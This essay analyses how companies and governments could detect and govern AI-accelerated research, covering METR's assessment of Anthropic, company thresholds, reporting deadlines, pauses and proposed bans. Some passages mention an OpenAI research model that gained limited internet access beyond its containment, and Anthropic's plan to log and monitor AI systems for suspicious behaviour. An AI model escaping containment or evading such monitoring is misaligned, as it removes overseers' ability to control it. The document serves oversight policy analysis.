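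METR read the private version of the report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but it thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. People who read only the public version would have had much less reason to suspect this.

Evaluators with access inside AI companies can't always publish what they find. Anthropic could redact parts of the November assessment, although METR had the right to say that it had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redactions. For an earlier report on the risk that AI agents would deliberately cause harm inside companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning, but each company could decide which non-public evidence METR published.

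### What independent access would have to include

To give early warning, evaluators would need at least:

- scores and completion dates for every major model, released or not
- permission to run their own tests on the strongest internal models
- records of how compute divides between training, experiments, AI for staff and customers
- generation times, with the gain in capability from each generation
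- interviews and surveys that they design themselves
- the right to publish their estimate of the acceleration factor and its uncertainty without the company's approval

METR had much of this access at Anthropic and could share its main conclusions freely. But that was a one-time assessment, and early warning requires regular access. Companies could send evaluators a few figures every month, and a sudden change in those figures could trigger a full assessment.

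The work needs people as well as access. Repeating METR's assessment of Anthropic every quarter at five companies would take about eleven people all year, and more if the visits had to be more frequent. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes an evaluator who says METR and similar groups are badly under-resourced for the pace of AI development and struggle to build benchmarks fast enough. Money may now be less of a limit, since METR's *Updates* page reports about $71 million in commitments over the six months to August 2026.

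Companies have legitimate reasons for caution, because details of their methods could help competitors and evaluators are also targets for attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, although it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Toner and colleagues suggest giving governments detailed figures and the public more general ones. They add that strict legal requirements could make companies less willing to share information informally.

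Independent checks would still be necessary, because companies might understate automation to avoid regulation, as Chan and colleagues point out. Evaluators could, for instance, compare a company's compute records with its cloud bills. In March 2025, METR asked the US government to measure how far leading developers had automated their research, which would make the evidence depend less on voluntary cooperation.

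Chan and colleagues also suggest that companies report some figures to governments confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Averages would protect trade secrets but could hide rapid progress at the company that matters most. If one of five companies were progressing at ten times the old pace and the other four hadn't sped up at all, the average would be only 2.8 times the old pace. Governments would also need to know the highest figure.

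## Thresholds, deadlines and pauses set by companies and governments

A regular estimate of the acceleration factor would be of little use if nobody had to act when it rose. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published rules on what they will do once AI takes over enough of their research, and some governments have begun to set deadlines.

### What the companies have promised

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July sets a threshold for automated research. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if automation has caused a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

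For the second, Anthropic must "observe or expect" overall AI capability to improve at twice the baseline rate. The baseline is the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI or the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is higher. Automation must also plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even more acceleration if it continues.

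Doubling the rate of progress can require more than doubling the rate of algorithmic improvement. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that pace means achieving two years' growth in one, or 81-fold. If training compute still only triples, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 27-fold in a year, which would normally take three years.

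At the threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious research projects on security and an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It would also test its models' alignment systematically, improve its own search for ways round its safeguards, and publish its findings for at least one independent expert to review. None of this requires Anthropic to slow down. In the policy, Anthropic recommends much stricter measures for the whole industry, such as security that could withstand the most capable states and a company's own chief executive, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

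OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) also has two, one for faster research and one for full automation.

| Company and level | Trigger | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models can replace all research staff, or progress doubles because of automation | Security research, full logging, alignment tests, outside review |
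| OpenAI, High | Every researcher gains the equivalent of a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research scientist, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of AI has made progress "substantially" faster than historical rates | Stronger protection of models against theft |
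| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | Stronger protection still |

A company whose progress had doubled could reach Anthropic's threshold and still be far below OpenAI's fivefold one. It might also have reached Google's, depending on what Google DeepMind counts as substantial. OpenAI could confirm a fivefold speed-up only after several months. If that took three months, its models would have made as much progress as in fifteen months at the 2024 pace. The other trigger for OpenAI's Critical level, a superhuman research scientist, could come earlier, but there is no agreed test for one.

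OpenAI promises to halt only at the level that is hardest to reach. Anthropic used to make a similar promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It still says it would strongly consider pausing if that would make its models safer.

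### How Anthropic's threshold came to be met

METR first reviewed Anthropic's case on automated research early in 2026. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed on this evidence alone. Other evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much research could accelerate before full automation.

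By August, Anthropic had updated its threshold. In the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), the company estimated that the speed-up from AI was less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the true figure was above two.

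METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

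Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe its risks to investors in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Zinner compared three versions of that filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Three days later, METR published its estimate that the pace had doubled, and Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already met the threshold.

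On 9 November, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. In a filing the next day, Anthropic said that the company had met it, judging by its general pace and the models it expected to build next, not by anything its current models had shown. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first concerns one model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

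The filing doesn't say which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models, but Anthropic had redacted them. Outsiders therefore can't check the main reason for the decision.

### A line drawn through the middle of the error bars

METR's plausible range for the acceleration factor runs from 1.3 to 3, so the measurement alone doesn't show whether the factor has reached 2. Whether Anthropic has to act therefore depends on the standard of proof. It would not yet have to act if the standard were clear evidence of a doubling, but it would have had to act by the summer if the standard were only that the evidence didn't rule one out. The policy requires only that automation be a plausible cause, but it doesn't specify how sure Anthropic must be that the doubling has happened.

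The choice of baseline matters just as much. METR's estimate from the trend in benchmark scores is 1.9 for Anthropic's models alone and 1.4 for all developers' models. The policy refers to the fastest extended progress that "we've observed", which could mean progress at Anthropic or anywhere in the industry. If it means the industry, OpenAI's rapid gains from reasoning models would raise the baseline, and there might be no doubling.

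Estimates of the speed-up also changed quickly. Mowshowitz notes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 only six weeks before METR's report, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. A rule that required experts to agree first could easily have come into force a year late.

Allowing for expected progress is a sensible answer to this problem, because benchmark scores reflect research that a company has already done. But a forecast is easier to adjust than a measurement, and Anthropic both makes the forecast and has to act on it. In this case Anthropic had fairly little to lose by reaching the threshold, which required no pause and mostly called for work it already had reason to do. If the threshold had required Anthropic to stop training, the difference between 1.97 and 2 would have been worth billions of dollars,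 giving the company a strong incentive to settle on the lower number.

Companies may be more candid when less is at stake. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was at first sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports but now thinks they reveal a lot that the company didn't have to disclose, some of it alarming. There is probably a trade-off, because the harsher the consequences of crossing a threshold, the less we can trust a company to announce that it has crossed its own.

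A series of smaller thresholds would make the exact number less important. If some duties began at 1.5 and more at 2 and 3, a dispute over 1.97 would affect only the duties that begin at 2. In its policy, Anthropic suggests adding thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure and have milder consequences. It had one in March 2025, for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. An outside evaluator could also make the decision, though it would need to see the evidence. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain METR's full report and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

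### Legal deadlines at a faster pace

According to GovAI, laws in California, New York and the European Union build on company frameworks like Anthropic's. California and New York require large developers to publish a framework, but mostly let them choose their own thresholds. A company could therefore comply with the law while its research sped up tenfold, as long as it followed its own framework.

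California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours from January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, the first American state to do so, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The faster research goes, the more old-pace progress fits into each period:

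| Period | Calendar time | At 2 times the old pace | At 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, incident report | 72 hours | 6 days | 30 days |
| California, incident report | 15 days | 30 days | 5 months |
| Outside review of an Anthropic risk report | 30 days | 2 months | 10 months |
| Longest gap between Anthropic's risk reports | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
| Illinois, audit | 1 year | 2 years | 10 years |

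The New York deadline would still be useful at ten times the old pace, but an annual audit would mostly describe models the company had long since replaced. The Illinois audits may also start too late, since Todd's extrapolation has AI doing nearly all of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027, before the first audit.

The 15-day and 72-hour deadlines start only when a company discovers an incident, such as an injury caused by a model that has escaped its developer's control. Faster research isn't an incident, so a company whose progress had sped up tenfold without one would have nothing to report under these deadlines. A more relevant California rule requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. At ten times the old pace, a company would make two and a half years' worth of progress in that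 time.

Penalties may also be too small to matter. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation. In *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发*, the business reporter 龙 puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $50 billion by the end of June 2026, so a $1 million fine would equal about ten minutes of revenue.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that companies should consider when they look for large-scale risks. Companies that sign the code also choose when to run lighter tests during development, and they can tie these tests to training compute or the stage of development instead of the date. Such tests would become more frequent as development sped up, but the code's six-monthly updates on the most capable models would not. The code doesn't specify how much automation must speed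 up research to count as dangerous, so each company decides for itself.

Anthropic's reporting rules have a similar gap. A risk report can describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later. A model that staff began to use just after one cut-off date might therefore not appear in a report for seven months. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis within 30 days if it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, but the 30 days start only when it makes that decision.

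### A two-week wait

Rules can also slow the research itself. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. He called the wait an experiment.

A fixed wait has more effect as research speeds up, because it takes up a larger part of each trip round the feedback loop. Suppose a new model contributes to research only after the wait, and that the next model can't progress without it:

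| Time from one model to the next | With the 14-day wait | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.5 months | 8% |
| 3 months | 3.5 months | 15% |
| 6 weeks | 8 weeks | 33% |
| 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 100% |

If every improvement to the AI workforce had to wait 14 days, the company could complete at most 26 rounds of improvement a year. Ord's theorem implies that capability could then never reach infinity at a finite date, although it could still grow dangerously fast. The wait would also guarantee a safety team time to test each model before it helps to build its successor, but if progress were ten times faster than before, the team would have two weeks to examine what used to be months of progress.

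The real effect is smaller than in the table, because the company keeps using the previous model during the wait. The company could also avoid the wait by improving a model in many small steps, none of which counts as a new frontier model. Better tools around an existing model might not count either. The rule therefore needs a clear definition of a new model, perhaps based on how much the capability score has risen since the last wait.

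### Six weeks of delay for two or three days

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had put off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research would continue.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This is plausible because, during the delay, staff can keep finding better methods to use in the training run and new chips keep arriving. More generally, Gan points out that a laboratory that pauses reaches each later level of capability with more compute than it would have had without the pause.

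In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the later monthly risk of catastrophe at each level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. At that rate, six more weeks of safety work before dangerous capabilities arrived would reduce the risk by about 11%, while two or three more days would reduce it by less than 1%. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that a delay mainly helps if it postpones the dangerous capability as well as the training run.

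The estimate leaves out some benefits the delay might have. A security flaw that Anthropic fixes before January can't endanger the next model, however soon that model arrives. The company also showed that it would hold back a training run without an accident forcing it to. This was a change from October, when Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's filing as a refusal to slow down unilaterally. In his reading, Anthropic's core business plan was to close the research loop, and the company expected to lose to its rivals if it failed.

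Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause protects the public but does not slow research inside the company. If the pause lasts, outsiders will be judging the pace of progress from older models.

OpenAI has paused for more immediate reasons. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has since kept live internet access out of frontier training and can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

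These pauses gave OpenAI time to repair its containment, and they show that a leading company can stop its largest projects at short notice. But a pause of the same length loses more progress when research is faster. If research sped up tenfold, a company that stopped training for eleven days would lose as much progress as it used to make in almost four months. The company would then have the strongest commercial reasons to keep going when an accident would be hardest to contain.

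### Slowing down alone or together

Anthropic had made a wider case for slowing down since June, when Favaro and Clark published *When AI builds itself*. The essay argued for making it possible to slow or temporarily stop frontier development so that society and alignment research could keep up, though Fortune (2026) described it as a call for an industry-wide pause. In September, Amodei went further and urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR's staff were then inside the company, collecting the evidence that its pace had doubled.

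Some critics see such appeals as marketing, or as an attempt to have governments restrict Anthropic's competitors, especially those that publish their models openly. One analyst took the message to mean that everyone else should stop while Anthropic was ahead, and predicted that it would encourage every country to invest in AI. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, offered a kinder explanation. He said an AI company contains people who care about its value, people who want to build the next model and people who sincerely fear the results. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* says the warning was right but argues that Anthropic understated both the danger and the difficulty of controlling it.

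The main practical problem with a pause, as Favaro and Clark acknowledged, is that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, the equipment has many other uses, and anyone who continues in secret could take the lead while everyone else stops.

In Gan's model, if a country with a six-month lead stopped completely on its own, its rival would need 12 months to catch up, because 81% of the rival's initial progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. On these numbers, a leader can pause for a few weeks at an acceptable risk. A longer pause is riskier, and even a slowdown that preserves the lead would let the rival catch up faster later.

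Slowing down alone can increase the danger to the world. Gan finds this for two domestic rules, a monthly ceiling on risk and a delay before new models join the research (similar to Anthropic's wait). Both make a catastrophe caused by the leader less likely, but they slow the leader most in the late stages, when a racing rival can catch up at a dangerous level of capability. This is a serious objection to one country requiring the 14-day wait by law, though the result depends on assumptions about a rival that nobody has measured.

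An agreement between the two countries avoids this problem as long as each can detect cheating and respond in time. Gan calculates how long such an agreement could last if both sides kept adding chips. A rival that cheated at the start would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, whose progress is frozen. A rival that began cheating after two years would need less than six months, so inspectors would have to find violations much sooner.

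| Terms of the pause | How long cooperation lasts |
|---|---|
| Basic agreement | 18.9 months |
| With matched, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| With monitoring at half the cost | 31.8 months |
| With monitoring at twice the cost | It never starts |

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would have the United States and China pause for five years, from 2035 to 2040. The agreements in the table would all be much shorter. Growth in compute shortens the time to respond, so the obvious remedy is to limit new chips as well as research. That would be expensive, because the same chips also serve customers.

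### Speed limits and bans

A government could cap the pace of research instead of stopping it, for example at twice the rate before AI contributed much. That would spread a steep rise over more calendar time without giving up the benefits of better AI. But inspectors would have to measure the acceleration factor, which would raise the same disputes over baselines and error bars as Anthropic's threshold. By the time they had shown that a company was over the limit, the extra progress would already have happened.

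Limiting compute would be easier, since inspectors can count chips. In Gan's model, however, the pace of progress grows only with the square root of research compute, so halving the pace requires cutting that compute by three quarters. If AI then made research ten times as productive, holding the pace steady would require cutting research compute to a hundredth of its previous level. Legislators would therefore have to keep tightening the limit as AI improved. If compute is a stricter bottleneck than Gan assumes, smaller cuts would be enough.

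U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Supporters see a ban as the only rule that doesn't rely on companies to judge their own progress. *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), in the magazine Reason, objects that the bill reaches far beyond superintelligence.

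In November Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. It would target the feedback loop directly, but legislators would have to choose among competing definitions of the term. The loosest would outlaw ordinary work at every leading company. The strictest requires full autonomy, so a company could legally automate everything else as long as it kept one person in the process. A limit on how much faster AI may make research would avoid both extremes, but it would again depend on an estimate like the one METR and Anthropic spent the autumn trying to establish.
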